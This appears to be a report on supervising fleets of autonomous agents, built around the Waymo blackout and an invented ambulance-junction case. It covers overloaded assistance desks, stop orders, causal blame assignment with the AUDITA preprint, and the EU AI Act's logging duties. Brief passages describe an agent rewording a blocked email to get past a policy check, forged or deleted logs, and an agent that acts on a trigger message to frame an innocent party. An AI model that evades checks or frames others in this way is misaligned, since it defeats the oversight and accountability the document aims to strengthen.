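Before Waymo gave this explanation, several experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that the cars might have rejected the assistants' advice or that the company might have managed the queue badly. Waymo's account is plausible. The timing of the surge fits the ambulance's delay, but it fits the car at the substation less well, since that car was in the way more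 than two hours earlier. Outsiders would need the assistance desk's log to determine the cause.

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. It also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company told the city's elected supervisors on 2 March 2026 that it had improved training for its hotline staff and started sorting problems by urgency.

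At the same hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, the ratio of remote assistants to vehicles, or when the company would have more capacity. They also did not say how many extra staff they had hired. Two weeks earlier, Waymo had published worldwide figures of 70 assistants and 3,000 vehicles, but the number of assistants available to San Francisco that evening remains unknown.

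Waymo also withheld the number of robotaxi stoppages at first. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company called the number a trade secret at a regulator's conference on 9 January. Waymo released it voluntarily three weeks later, but the city still cannot see where each stoppage happened or how long it lasted.

### How an assistance desk becomes overloaded

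A desk with plenty of spare capacity can fail within minutes. Suppose that 800 vehicles share 20 assistants, and that each request takes one minute. (All figures in this example are invented, though one assistant for every 40 vehicles is close to Waymo's overall ratio.) On an ordinary evening, each vehicle asks for help once every two hours:

- 800 vehicles ÷ 120 minutes = 6.7 requests a minute, so about 7 of the 20 assistants are busy

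During a power cut, each vehicle needs help after six minutes of driving. If all 800 kept moving, they would make 133 requests a minute, but the desk can answer only 20. Once the queue has settled:

- 800 vehicles ÷ 20 answers a minute = 40 minutes from one answer to the next for each vehicle
- 40 − 6 minutes of driving − 1 minute of help = 33 minutes of waiting
- 20 vehicles a minute × 33 minutes = 660 vehicles waiting

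Only 120 of the 140 vehicles are driving at any moment, and assistants are helping the other 20, even though no assistant has worked slowly and no car has broken a rule.

The queue also forms quickly. In the first two minutes the vehicles make about 267 requests, and the desk can complete at most 40. By then more than 220 cars are standing still, and a manager has not had time to look into the first complaint.

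The desk would need at least 115 assistants to prevent a lasting queue on the worst evening, and hiring that many would be expensive. The operator could instead reduce the number of cars on the road to 140, the most that 20 assistants can keep moving, or make the cars request help less often. The desk can just keep up if each car drives for 39 minutes between requests, so a blackout marker like Waymo's could help more than a few extra staff.

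Moving the car that is blocking the ambulance to the head of the queue would help the ambulance most. If assistants answer in order of arrival, that car waits 33 minutes. With 20 assistants on one-minute calls, someone becomes free every three seconds on average, so a car at the head of the queue would get an answer almost at once, even on the worst evening. The fleet operator in the junction case could have met its two-minute duty without hiring anyone, provided that its system could identify which car was in an ambulance's way.

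The order in which assistants answer robotaxis also matters because one robotaxi can block another, as Smith noticed in the pictures from San Francisco. An assistant who answers the second car in a line can't get it moving until someone has released the first. Smith suspects that companies find this hard to handle when their systems treat every car as independent.

### Controls that act on many agents

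An operator can limit the damage before anyone deals with each car individually, mainly by using rate limits, geofences, fleet-wide stops and fallback states.

A *rate limit* caps how much agents may do in a given time. A fleet could stop accepting trips whenever it receives more calls for assistance than its desk can answer. In the example above, calls can jump almost at once from 7 a minute to over 100, so software should apply the limit automatically and leave a person to decide when to lift it. A false alarm would lose the fleet a few minutes of bookings. A similar cap on a program that issues refunds or switches electrical equipment limits the harm a fault can do before someone notices.

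A *geofence* is a boundary on a map that agents must not cross. San Francisco requests one by sending "avoid the area" messages, but those about the Grant Avenue fire did not keep the street clear. The city's emergency and fire departments want the messages to feed directly into Waymo's software, but at the March hearing the company's representative could not commit to this. Even an automatic geofence only keeps new cars out, so the order must also include instructions for how the cars already inside should leave.

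A *fleet-wide stop* can mean refusing new trips, ending current trips early, sending cars to their depots, or halting them where they stand, and the differences matter in an emergency. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert quoted in Fortune, thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. Waymo's incident manager told the supervisors that the company had not done so at once because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations.

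Koopman's position is the stronger one while a power cut is still spreading, because a company can refuse new trips without abandoning any passenger. However, an earlier suspension might not have cleared the streets quickly, because refusing new trips does not move cars that are already stuck. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the service had stopped.

A *fallback state* is the condition an agent enters when it cannot continue normally. For cars, engineers call this a minimal risk condition, such as being parked at the side of the road. Smith wants the industry's classification standard to set a minimum for what counts as one. In his view, a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, and waits there for advice, arguably belongs at level 3 of automation, which relies on a person as backup, rather than level 4, which should manage without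 one.

### When stopping is the hazard

In November 2026 a Waymo stopped on light-rail tracks in San Diego as the barriers came down around it. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu* reports that its two passengers got out and the empty car then reversed through a barrier. Nobody was hurt. A "stop when unsure" rule would have been dangerous there because it would have kept the car on the tracks.

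A stopped vehicle can also run out of power while it waits. Dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that some ran out of battery as they waited. A car that an assistant could have released then needed a tow truck. Operators should therefore account for the charge that cars use while waiting, and move those with little charge first.

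Each kind of agent needs a fallback that suits its work. These examples are suggestions, not settled standards:

| Agent | Harm from simply stopping | Safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Blocks a lane, junction or level crossing | Continue slowly to a place where it blocks nobody |
| Delivery drone | Drains its battery as it hovers | Land at a site that the operator chose before take-off |
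| Signal controller | Leaves the lights dark or frozen | Follow a fixed timetable stored at the junction |
| Controller of a grid battery | Causes a sudden loss of power if many stop together | Reduce output gradually to a preset level |
| Program that takes orders | Charges a customer without placing the order | Complete or reverse the current order, then accept no more |

All of these fallbacks should work without a network, because an emergency may cut the connection as well as the power. They are needed even when an agent's identity can be withdrawn, because withdrawing a car's identity does not move it out of the way.

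### Who may order a stop

San Francisco could not give Waymo orders on the night of the power cut because state agencies regulate robotaxis. Mayor Daniel Lurie instead called Waymo's chief executive and asked her to get the cars off the road immediately, and he said afterwards that the company complied. Over the next three hours he sent her five texts naming streets that her cars were blocking, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

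The mayor had already had to text the company during an emergency in June 2025, when "avoid the area" messages and five hotline calls brought no effective response. This is a fragile way to stop a fleet. A fire captain does not have the chief executive's number, and a city with ten fleets would need ten such contacts. (According to KQED, a California law of 2024 gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds.)

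A city and its fleets can agree in advance who may give which order. For the junction case, with invented posts and times, the agreement might look like this:

| Order | Who may give it | What the operator's system does | Who may end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep out of a street | Fire or ambulance control room | Sends cars round it and guides those inside out | The same control room; lapses after 30 minutes unless renewed |
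| Move this car | Any emergency crew at the scene | Puts the car first in the assistance queue; after two minutes, lets the crew drive it | The operator, once the car is clear |
| Accept no new trips | City emergency manager or fleet operator | Completes current trips, then parks cars off the road | Both together |
| Halt every car at once | City emergency manager and fleet operator together | Stops cars as soon as they are clear of junctions and crossings | Both together, after a safety check |

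The last order makes sense only when moving is more dangerous than stopping, for example if an attacker has taken over the driving software. It needs two people because a forged or mistaken order could block the whole city. The smaller orders need only one person, because an ambulance crew with a patient has no time to find a second person. Each order should be signed, and the log should show who gave it, when each car received it and when the last car carried it out.

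With such an agreement, the ambulance crew at the junction would have sent the "move this car" order as soon as they saw the robotaxi. The agreement would not have bound the navigation company, which is not a party to it, so the fleet operator would have to reject routes into closed streets itself.

### Faults that only totals reveal

One car's query about a dark traffic signal looks like normal caution, but hundreds of these queries within 15 minutes mean that the fleet is about to block the city. Each car has access only to its own query, so someone has to count them across the fleet to spot the problem.

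In an invented example, 10,000 home batteries are each allowed to charge at up to 5 kilowatts, and each has an agent that looks for the cheapest hour. If the price drops at 10 p.m. and every agent immediately starts charging at full power, demand jumps by 50 megawatts. Every battery is within its limit, so checking the agents one by one would find nothing wrong. The network operator could require each agent to start at a random time in the 15 minutes after the price drop, which would slow the increase to about 3.3 megawatts a minute.

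Some problems show up only in totals collected over months. In Santoro's hypothetical city, investment slowly drifts towards richer districts, but no daily decision looks clearly wrong. To spot the problem, someone would have to compare spending by neighbourhood over a year and have a view of what a fair division would be.

Cities rarely have the necessary counts. On the day of the power cut, San Francisco identified 42 incidents with driverless cars, mostly from people's calls to the city, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo counted 1,593 stoppages. The two numbers measure different things, but the gap suggests that a city can learn little from complaints alone, especially when its staff are too busy to write reports. San Francisco has asked regulators to make companies disclose the number, duration and location of stoppages. For live supervision, a count for each district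 would be enough, but the city would need it within a minute or so.

### Control towers and city frameworks

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan for watching agents centrally. It aims to move half of federal services and operations to AI within two years. McMullen writes that people and AI will continuously audit the logs that the government's "control tower" collects from federal agents. Such a tower could reveal, for example, that 50 tax agents had started making the same mistake.

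She reports no trials of the tower, and does not explain who could halt an agent or what would happen to its unfinished cases. An AI auditor might also share the blind spots of the agents it checks, and a model's stated reasoning is unreliable evidence of what caused its actions. The tower is for agents that answer to one government, so it would not give a city power over a private fleet or a foreign navigation company.

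*SORA-ATMAS* (2025), a framework for whole cities, combines the outputs of agents in different city services and applies rules across them. For example, one rule allows traffic rerouting only when the system has validated the weather conditions. A similar rule at the junction could hold back a route until the navigation agent had checked the closure feed. But the claim that the framework maintains its performance at larger scales is based on calculation, and the framework assumes a common layer that all the agents obey.

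### Testing a stop before an emergency

Waymo's fixes have had no public test in a blackout of the same size. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several of the company's cars blocked flooded junctions in the city during heavy rain in November 2026, and that Waymo paused the service. A blackout marker does not help with flooding, and the next emergency may be neither a blackout nor a flood.

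San Francisco has asked regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, along with tabletop and on-road exercises to test them. A useful exercise would deliberately overload the assistance desk. The company could park 50 cars in awkward places on a closed site and have simulated cars flood the desk with requests. An ambulance crew would then ask for one particular car to be moved, and observers would time the response.

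## Reconstructing an incident and assigning responsibility

Once the ambulance has got past, someone has to work out why it waited and who should answer for the delay. The investigator might be a city official, an insurer's engineer or a member of an accident board, but the work follows the same steps:

1. Preserve the records and the software that was running.
2. Define the outcome that needs explaining.
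3. Trace back from it to the messages and omissions that could have mattered.
4. Test each of these by *counterfactual replay*, which means re-running the incident with one action changed to see whether the outcome changes.
5. Compare each party's conduct with the duty register.
6. Report the result, including what remains uncertain.

### From the records to a list of candidates

Every organisation involved has to suspend routine deletion to preserve the records, and fleets have to copy video before their cars overwrite it. A replay also needs the versions of the driving software, map and language model in use at the time. If another company hosts the language model, it may retire that version before the investigation ends, so the investigator should ask the company early to keep it available.

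The wording of the outcome affects who counts as having caused it. Suppose car 417 stopped at 12:03:10, the ambulance pulled up behind it at 12:03:30, and the car moved off at 12:09:30. (These times and the other details of the junction case below are invented.) The fleet operator's two-minute deadline passed at 12:05:10. The operator's slowness did not cause the outcome "the ambulance had to wait", because the ambulance would have waited 100 seconds even if the operator had only just met its deadline. It did cause the outcome "the ambulance waited more than two minutes". The investigator should settle the wording before examining anyone's conduct, and should report whether another wording would change the result. The rest of this example uses the second wording.

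The investigator then follows the records backwards. The car's log leads to the route, and the record of that route cites the car's request. The investigator has to use position data and camera footage to establish the link where one agent affected another without a message, as when the ambulance stopped behind the car.

The investigator identifies omissions by checking, for each duty in the duty register that was in force at the time, whether the required action took place. Without the register, the list of omissions would include everyone who did not move car 417 that day, although only the fleet operator had a duty to move it.

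The log should also include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, changes the text and tries again with a person's approval. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or found a way around it.

### Causes, back-up causes and omissions

An action is a *but-for cause* if the harm would not have happened without it. The route was a but-for cause of the long wait, because without it the car would have taken another street.

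This test fails when several things could each have caused the harm on their own. Suppose two robotaxis from different fleets stop one behind the other in a single lane, blocking the ambulance. If the investigator removes either car from the reconstruction, the other still blocks the lane. Testing each car separately therefore clears both fleets, although the ambulance would have got through if neither car had been there. This is called *overdetermination*, and the remedy is to test the two cars together.

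*Pre-emption* involves a back-up cause that never takes effect. Suppose the second robotaxi was heading for the same spot but pulled over round the corner when it detected the first. If the first car had not been there, the second would have blocked the ambulance. Under the but-for test, the first car is therefore not a cause, even though it was the only one in the way. To avoid this mistake, the investigator has to imagine the first car absent while keeping the recorded fact that the second never reached the lane.

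An *omission* is a cause if the missing action would have prevented the harm. The investigator tests this by adding the action to the replay.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to put a number on responsibility in 2004. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, apply it to a definition of causation that Halpern published in 2015:

- Degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (|X| + |W|)

X is a *minimal cause set*, a group of actions or omissions with no unnecessary members. If all of them had been different, the harm would have been averted. W is the *witness set*, the recorded facts that the test has to hold fixed. The vertical bars give the number of items in each set.

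| Situation | Minimal cause set | Witness set | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm would not have happened without the route | The route | Empty | 1 ÷ (1 + 0) = 1 |
| Two cars each suffice to block the lane | Both cars | Empty | 1 ÷ (2 + 0) = 1/2 each |
| One car blocks the lane and another would have taken its place | The first car | The second car did not reach the lane | 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1/2 |

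A party's degree of responsibility is the highest degree assigned to any of its actions or omissions, so it gains nothing by splitting one command into three messages. The degrees of different parties don't have to add up to one.

In the last row of the table, the first car's degree falls to a half because of a car that blocked nobody, which is awkward. Du and Chen avoid this by first discarding actions whose effects never reached the outcome. That would remove the second car and leave the first with a degree of 1. In incidents where adding another cause can never prevent the harm, their method identifies the same causes as the NESS test from tort law, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm.

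### What a replay can establish

A replay starts from the state recorded just before an action, changes the action, and runs the agents and the street forward from there. The investigator should first run it without any changes. If that doesn't reproduce the incident, the investigator should put little trust in the other results.

The investigator must also choose a replacement for the original action. If the replay deletes the route, car 417 has no instructions and might wait at the kerb or find its own way down the closed street. If the replay gives the navigation agent the closure notice and requests a new route, it instead tests whether the agent would have obeyed the notice. For an omission, the replacement should come from a written duty rather than the investigator's own idea of good conduct. Du and Chen take the registered rules of the supervisor who failed to act and run them on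 the sensor readings from the time. In the junction case, the replay would insert guidance that reaches the car early enough for it to clear the junction by 12:05:10.

Du and Chen could repeat a language model's behaviour exactly only by fixing its weights, settings and random seeds and running one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server. When a server handles several requests together, it may add numbers in a different order, and the tiny rounding differences can change the output. Nobody can impose these conditions on a model that another company hosts. The investigator then has to run many replays with and without the change, and compare how often the harm occurs. To guard against chance results, Du and Chen accept a cause only if the observed drop exceeds their chosen minimum by this margin:

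- Margin = 2 × √(ln(4 ÷ α) ÷ 2*n*)

Here *n* is the number of replays of each version, and α is the accepted risk of reporting a false cause. For a risk of 5%:

- 100 replays: 2 × √(4.38 ÷ 200) = 0.30
- 1,000 replays: 2 × √(4.38 ÷ 2,000) = 0.09

With 100 replays of each version, the frequency of harm would have to fall by at least 30 percentage points before the investigator could report a cause. An agent that only slightly raised the risk would go undetected. More replays can't help if the provider has changed the model since the incident, so Du and Chen also report how closely the replayed actions match the recorded ones.

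Replaying events on a street is harder still, because a simulator can run the car's software again but the investigator has to guess whether the ambulance driver would have waited, reversed or mounted the pavement. The investigator can run the simulation with different guesses. If clearing the car by 12:05:10 lets the ambulance through in nearly every run, the conclusion does not depend much on the simulator's accuracy.

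### The verdict at the junction

Suppose that the replays give these results:

| Action or omission | What happens if it is different | Degree | Breach of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance agent requests this street | Ambulance takes another street | 1 | No |
| City publishes the closure | Nothing changes, because the notice arrived too late to affect the route | 0 | No |
| Navigation agent sends the route | Car takes another street | 1 | No |
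| Car stops at the junction | Car drives on and the lane stays clear | 1 | No |
| Navigation agent sends another route after the stop | Nothing changes, because the car was waiting for an assistant | 0 | No |
| Fleet operator fails to clear the car in time | Ambulance waits no more than 100 seconds | 1 | Yes |

Three parties caused the long wait, including the ambulance service, which nobody would blame. Causation alone therefore can't show who is responsible, so the investigator also has to examine each party's duties.

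The navigation agent's delivery receipt shows that the closure notice arrived after the agent had sent the route, and the company had no duty to check the feed anyway. The company was therefore involved but not at fault. It was also not at fault for failing to correct the route later, because nobody had a duty to send a correction. The city and the fleet operator should assign that duty before the next power cut.

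The fleet operator is at fault because it had a duty to clear the car within two minutes, and doing so would have kept the wait short. The power cut may explain why the desk was overloaded, but the duty still applied on busy days.

It is less clear whether an assistant broke the operator's 30-second rule for opening urgent calls, because nobody recorded when this call was opened. Nian and colleagues allow three verdicts on a rule: complied, violated and undecidable. The investigator should report this rule as undecidable, without blaming or clearing the assistant.

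The finding in the navigation company's favour is only as reliable as the delivery receipt that supports it. The investigator should therefore state whether an outside witness held a hash of the company's log before the dispute began. The verdict does not settle whether the wait injured the patient, which is a medical question, or who has to pay, which depends on civil liability law.

### Dividing the blame with Shapley values

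Insurers who split a bill need shares that add up to the whole. The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, is one way to calculate them. To apply it to an accident, the investigator adds the causes one at a time in every possible order and notes which one brings about the harm in each order. Each cause's share is the fraction of orders in which it brings about the harm.

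If we consider only the route and the missing assistance, both are needed for the long wait, so whichever comes second brings it about. Each comes second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets 1/2. With the two robotaxis, either car is enough to cause the harm, so whichever comes first brings it about, and each again gets 1/2.

The Shapley values are the same in both cases, but the degrees of responsibility differ. The route and the missing assistance each have a degree of 1, because changing either would have prevented the long wait. The robotaxis each have a degree of 1/2, because removing only one would not have changed the outcome. This difference matters to a city that has to decide whose conduct to change, but not to insurers who only want to split a bill.

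Shapley values also do not account for duties. They would assign the ambulance service a third of the responsibility for the long wait because it was one of the three parties that caused it. Stelios Triantafyllou, Adish Singla and Goran Radanovic studied such methods in 2021 for agents that make a series of decisions together. According to Du and Chen's summary, the three researchers proved that Shapley values can fail to give agents an incentive to perform better, and that a related measure, the Banzhaf index, can assign too much blame.

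### Whether a language model can find the culprit

An investigator with thousands of log entries might ask a language model where the failure began. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this, called Who&When. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems of language-model agents. The agents were trying to answer questions by, for example, browsing the web and reading files. Three human experts spent 84 hours marking the earliest mistake in each log whose correction would have let the task succeed, and the agent that made it. They relied on their judgement rather than replaying the tasks, and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

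The best method for identifying the right agent gave the model the whole log at once. It succeeded in 53.5% of cases, but it found the right step only about 9% of the time, which is worse than the roughly 12% expected from random guessing. The best method for finding the right step showed the model one step at a time until it reported a mistake, and it succeeded in 14.2% of cases. On the longest logs, every method's accuracy on steps was close to zero.

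Later methods do better because they first reconstruct how information passed from one step to the next. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, the main model in the 2025 tests, and found the right step in 50.0% of the logs from automatically generated systems and 32.8% of those from a more complex hand-built system. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model and found the right agent in 72.3% of all 184 logs and the right step in 52.7%. When Deng and colleagues tried the 2025 methods with newer models, those methods found the right step at most 37.5% of the time.

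In one example, an agent retrieved a table of films, a second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing two rankings, and the final answer was five films instead of six. Only the final answer was visibly wrong. DeFA traced the table from step 12 to step 16 and then to the answer in step 19, which showed that the retrieved data was correct and that the error began with the comparison.

Scores are much higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, where DeFA found 80.3% of the faulty steps in a sample of 300 text logs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators planted errors in successful runs and kept only the runs that failed as a result. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also seems to make the errors easier to find. With the same model, simply reading the whole log at once found 17.9% of the faulty steps on the original benchmark and 69.7% on the new sample.

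Even DeFA gets the step wrong in nearly half of the original cases, so it is useful for deciding where to look first but not for accusing anyone. Both DeFA and Liao and colleagues' method also use a model to judge whether a correction would have worked, without running the correction. The title of a November paper states the objection to this: *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026).

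Another problem is that the benchmark allows only one culprit per log. Du and Chen report that in 58.7% of the Who&When logs, an agent with a checking or coordinating role stayed silent while another made the decisive mistake, and the label names only the agent that made the mistake. At the junction, a tool trained on such labels might identify the route as the cause and overlook the missing assistance.

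The tools are more reliable when their results are added up over many failures. In the logs from the hand-built system, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures. A fleet's operator could use such totals to choose which component to repair first.

### How AUDITA reaches a verdict

AUDITA, the system in Du and Chen's preprint, combines tamper-evident records with causal analysis and a duty register. Every message between agents contains its author, its content, citations of the messages it acts on, the physical or other effect it is meant to have, and a signature. A recorder adds each message to a log and regularly publishes a Merkle root. After an incident, the investigator defines the outcome as a condition that became true at a particular time, such as a robot coming within half a metre of a person. The software then works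 through these steps:

1. It sorts the messages into verified, suspect and missing ones, and uses only the verified ones as evidence.
2. It follows citations back from the outcome and adds any required actions that nobody took.
3. It discards messages whose intended effect never happened or never contributed to the outcome.
4. It searches the remaining candidates for minimal cause sets and calculates each party's degree.
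5. It replays the incident for each cause, and drops any cause that fails the test.
6. It reports whether each party had a duty, whether it breached the duty, whether this made a difference, and how serious the harm was. These correspond to the four elements of negligence in law.

When evidence is missing, AUDITA reports an agent's degree of responsibility as a range. In the two-robotaxi case, if someone deletes the second fleet's messages, AUDITA reports the first fleet's degree as between 1/2 and 1. The surviving evidence establishes the lower figure, and the upper figure allows for the possibility that the missing messages might have shown the first car to be the only cause. AUDITA also marks agents that faithfully passed on someone else's faulty instruction, so that readers can tell them apart from the source of the instruction.

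### AUDITA's results

Du and Chen compared AUDITA with other methods on two kinds of failure. The figures are average errors in the responsibility assigned to each agent, and zero is perfect:

| Method | Failures on maths problems | Simulated robot accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge that reads the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Changing one action at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.452 |
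| AUDITA without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| AUDITA with access to the correct answers | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| AUDITA without access to them | 0.159 | Not reported |

The maths failures came from teams of language-model agents, in which one agent made a plan, three solved the problem, one combined their answers and one checked the result. Some of the faults arose from deliberate interference, which Du and Chen matched to known types of failure. AUDITA's error was less than a third of the judge's. However, the "true" responsibility in this test follows AUDITA's own definitions of duty and degree. In 138 of the 145 failures, those definitions make both a solver and the combining agent responsible, so a judge that can name only one agent is bound to score badly. (The preprint gives the share of joint failures as 95–98% across the three sets of problems, but its own count for one set, 43 of 47, is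 91%.)

Shapley values are a fairer comparison because they, like AUDITA, can spread responsibility. Their results were much closer to AUDITA's, and were better with the smallest language model, where their error was 0.041 against AUDITA's 0.111.

Du and Chen set the robot accidents in a simulated facility and based them on 42 public records of real accidents, 11 of which involved a missing or defeated safeguard. Separate code calculated the correct result for each simulated accident, so AUDITA's perfect score shows that the software applies its definitions correctly, but not that those definitions suit real accidents. None of the 42 records contained an overdetermined accident, the kind that a simple but-for test handles worst. Du and Chen took that case from law and philosophy.

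The language-model judges are more worrying. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, they named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer, while AUDITA named nobody. In another 74 accidents, a machine started during maintenance and struck a worker because nobody had sent the required command to halt. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67–100% of runs unless the prompt listed the party that had failed to send the command as a possible culprit. The missing assistance at the junction is also a failure to act, so a city that asked a language model to judge the case should at least give it the duty register.

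### Forgery, insiders and unrecorded influence

Du and Chen also tested the effect of tampering with the records. Forged messages did not change AUDITA's verdict on signed records, because they failed verification. In an unsigned copy, the same forgeries led the analysis to blame an innocent party in all 450 trials. Deletions did affect the signed version, but in all 450 trials the range AUDITA reported included the true degree, and AUDITA identified who wrote the missing messages.

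Signatures don't stop an attacker who has a genuine key. A rival fleet could program its car to block the lane only when it receives a certain message from the navigation company, and to cite that message as its reason. If the investigator removes the message, the car does not block the lane, so the message is a but-for cause. In 600 simulated incidents, attacks like this always gave an innocent party a degree of 1. AUDITA identified the attacker each time and never found the innocent party at fault, because that party had breached no duty. But Du and Chen derived the attacks from their own theory, so a more inventive attacker might do better. They also assume that nobody steals a key.

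Influence outside the recorded channel is a bigger problem in traffic, where so much of it leaves no message. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination between agents outside that channel, AUDITA missed 0.157 of the responsibility on their scale, but it did not shift that responsibility to anyone else in any of 1,200 trials. The unrecorded share could be much higher in traffic. The experiments don't show how well AUDITA would work with wrong or missing sensor entries.

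The search for cause sets also slows as the number of candidates rises. It took 0.92 seconds with 8 candidates, 15 seconds with 12 and 62 seconds with 14, roughly doubling with each added candidate. At that rate, 20 candidates would take about 66 minutes and 30 would take 47 days. If someone needs an answer within a second, the search can handle only about eight candidates. An investigator can wait an hour, but would still have to reduce a citywide incident to about 20 candidates first, and might discard a real cause.

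All these results come from a preprint, and none involves a physical robot or a system in commercial use. AUDITA's advantage also depends on being able to replay the incident. On the Who&When logs, which cannot be replayed, a reduced version of AUDITA identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, while ordinary judges using the same model scored between 41.3% and 51.1%. A city that keeps logs but not the software and data needed to replay an incident should expect no benefit from AUDITA's causal analysis.

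### Verdicts that depend on the chosen duties

When Du and Chen changed only the duties and kept the causal facts the same, the finding of fault changed in 69.8% of incidents. The finding in the junction case also depends on the duties. If the supply contract had required the navigation company to correct a route within 30 seconds of receiving a closure notice, the company would be at fault on the same records, because its agent had three minutes to send a correction and never did. A company that helps write the register can therefore protect itself by leaving out its own duties. The city should publish the register before an incident, and every verdict should list the duties it was based on.

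Even a better register can't catch every harmful mistake. A navigation agent might follow all its rules and send a car down a lane that its map wrongly shows as wide enough. Du and Chen prove that when such honest mistakes are possible, no standard based only on the record can both clear everyone who met their duties and catch everyone whose wrong output caused harm. Their system clears the agent. That seems right for assigning fault, but the operator still has to correct the map.

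### Harm that builds up slowly

The procedure assumes that the harm happened at a particular time. The harm in Santoro's hypothetical city has no such moment, because investment drifts gradually towards richer districts. Du and Chen exclude this kind of cumulative harm unless it crosses a threshold.

An investigator could choose a threshold, but then each decision's degree of responsibility could fall as the harm grows. Suppose that 60 equal budget decisions are enough to push a poor district's funding below an agreed minimum. After exactly 60 decisions, reversing any one would bring the funding back above the minimum, so each decision has a degree of 1. After 100 decisions, 41 would have to be reversed, so each one's degree falls to 1/41, although the district is worse off.

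## Legal duties to keep records, disclose them and answer for harm

The verdict at the junction depended on four organisations handing over their logs. A company that may be at fault has little reason to do this unless a contract or a law requires it. Legal rights to the logs also depend on who is asking. A product regulator can often demand logs that the ambulance patient could get only through a court, and the city whose street was blocked may have no right to see them.

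### What regulators can demand under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Under its logging rule, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lives. The records must help people identify risks. They must also allow monitoring by the *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The Act lists minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The provider of a signal controller therefore decides which events are relevant, with help from the draft logging standards.

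Providers and deployers must each keep any logs under their own control for at least six months. Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets this duty for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets it for deployers. If the supplier hosts the controller's software on its own servers, the city may therefore have no logs to keep.

The provider must give national authorities access to the logs on request, as datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* explains. The Act does not extend this right of access to accident investigators, operators of neighbouring fleets or patients. It entitles people to an explanation of some decisions that high-risk systems help to make, but this entitlement does not cover critical infrastructure, which includes traffic control.

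Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them in a safe state. For a signal controller, the safe state would be its fixed timetable. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisational chart does not prove a deployer has done so. It recommends evidence that includes a named reviewer, the conditions for stepping in and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A fleet operator with those records could show an investigator when its desk opened the call from car 417.

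Article 73 covers serious incidents. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which includes a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established that its system probably played a part. The final deadlines run from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

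- 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for most other serious incidents

A provider may send an incomplete report first. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. This notice helps preserve the software for a counterfactual replay.

Even with these deadlines, the companies might not have to report the incident at the junction. Traffic flowed again after six minutes, so the disruption was hardly irreversible. If the patient died, the signal controller's provider would have to report the death only if its product had probably contributed to it, and in the invented replays the closure notice made no difference. DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised the definition's vague terms. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious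 AI incidents* offers examples, but a company would still have to judge its own product's role without the other companies' logs.

### Which city systems are high-risk

The Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a *safety component* in the operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this a narrow gateway because a system must meet several conditions at once.

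Draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* broadly classify systems as high-risk if they act rather than only inform. Software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, as is a controller that exchanges data with road users and gives some of them priority. The Commission mentions obstructed ambulances as one possible result if the controller fails. A platform that analyses traffic but does not itself change anything is not high-risk.

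The line between high-risk and other systems is harder to follow for electricity. The Commission counts a system that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability. But it excludes a system that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check, because this merely enriches the operator's decision. The same software could fit both descriptions. The Commission also excludes forecasts of grid imbalances because it considers their link to any harm too indirect, though it accepts that a bad forecast could affect the stability of the grid.

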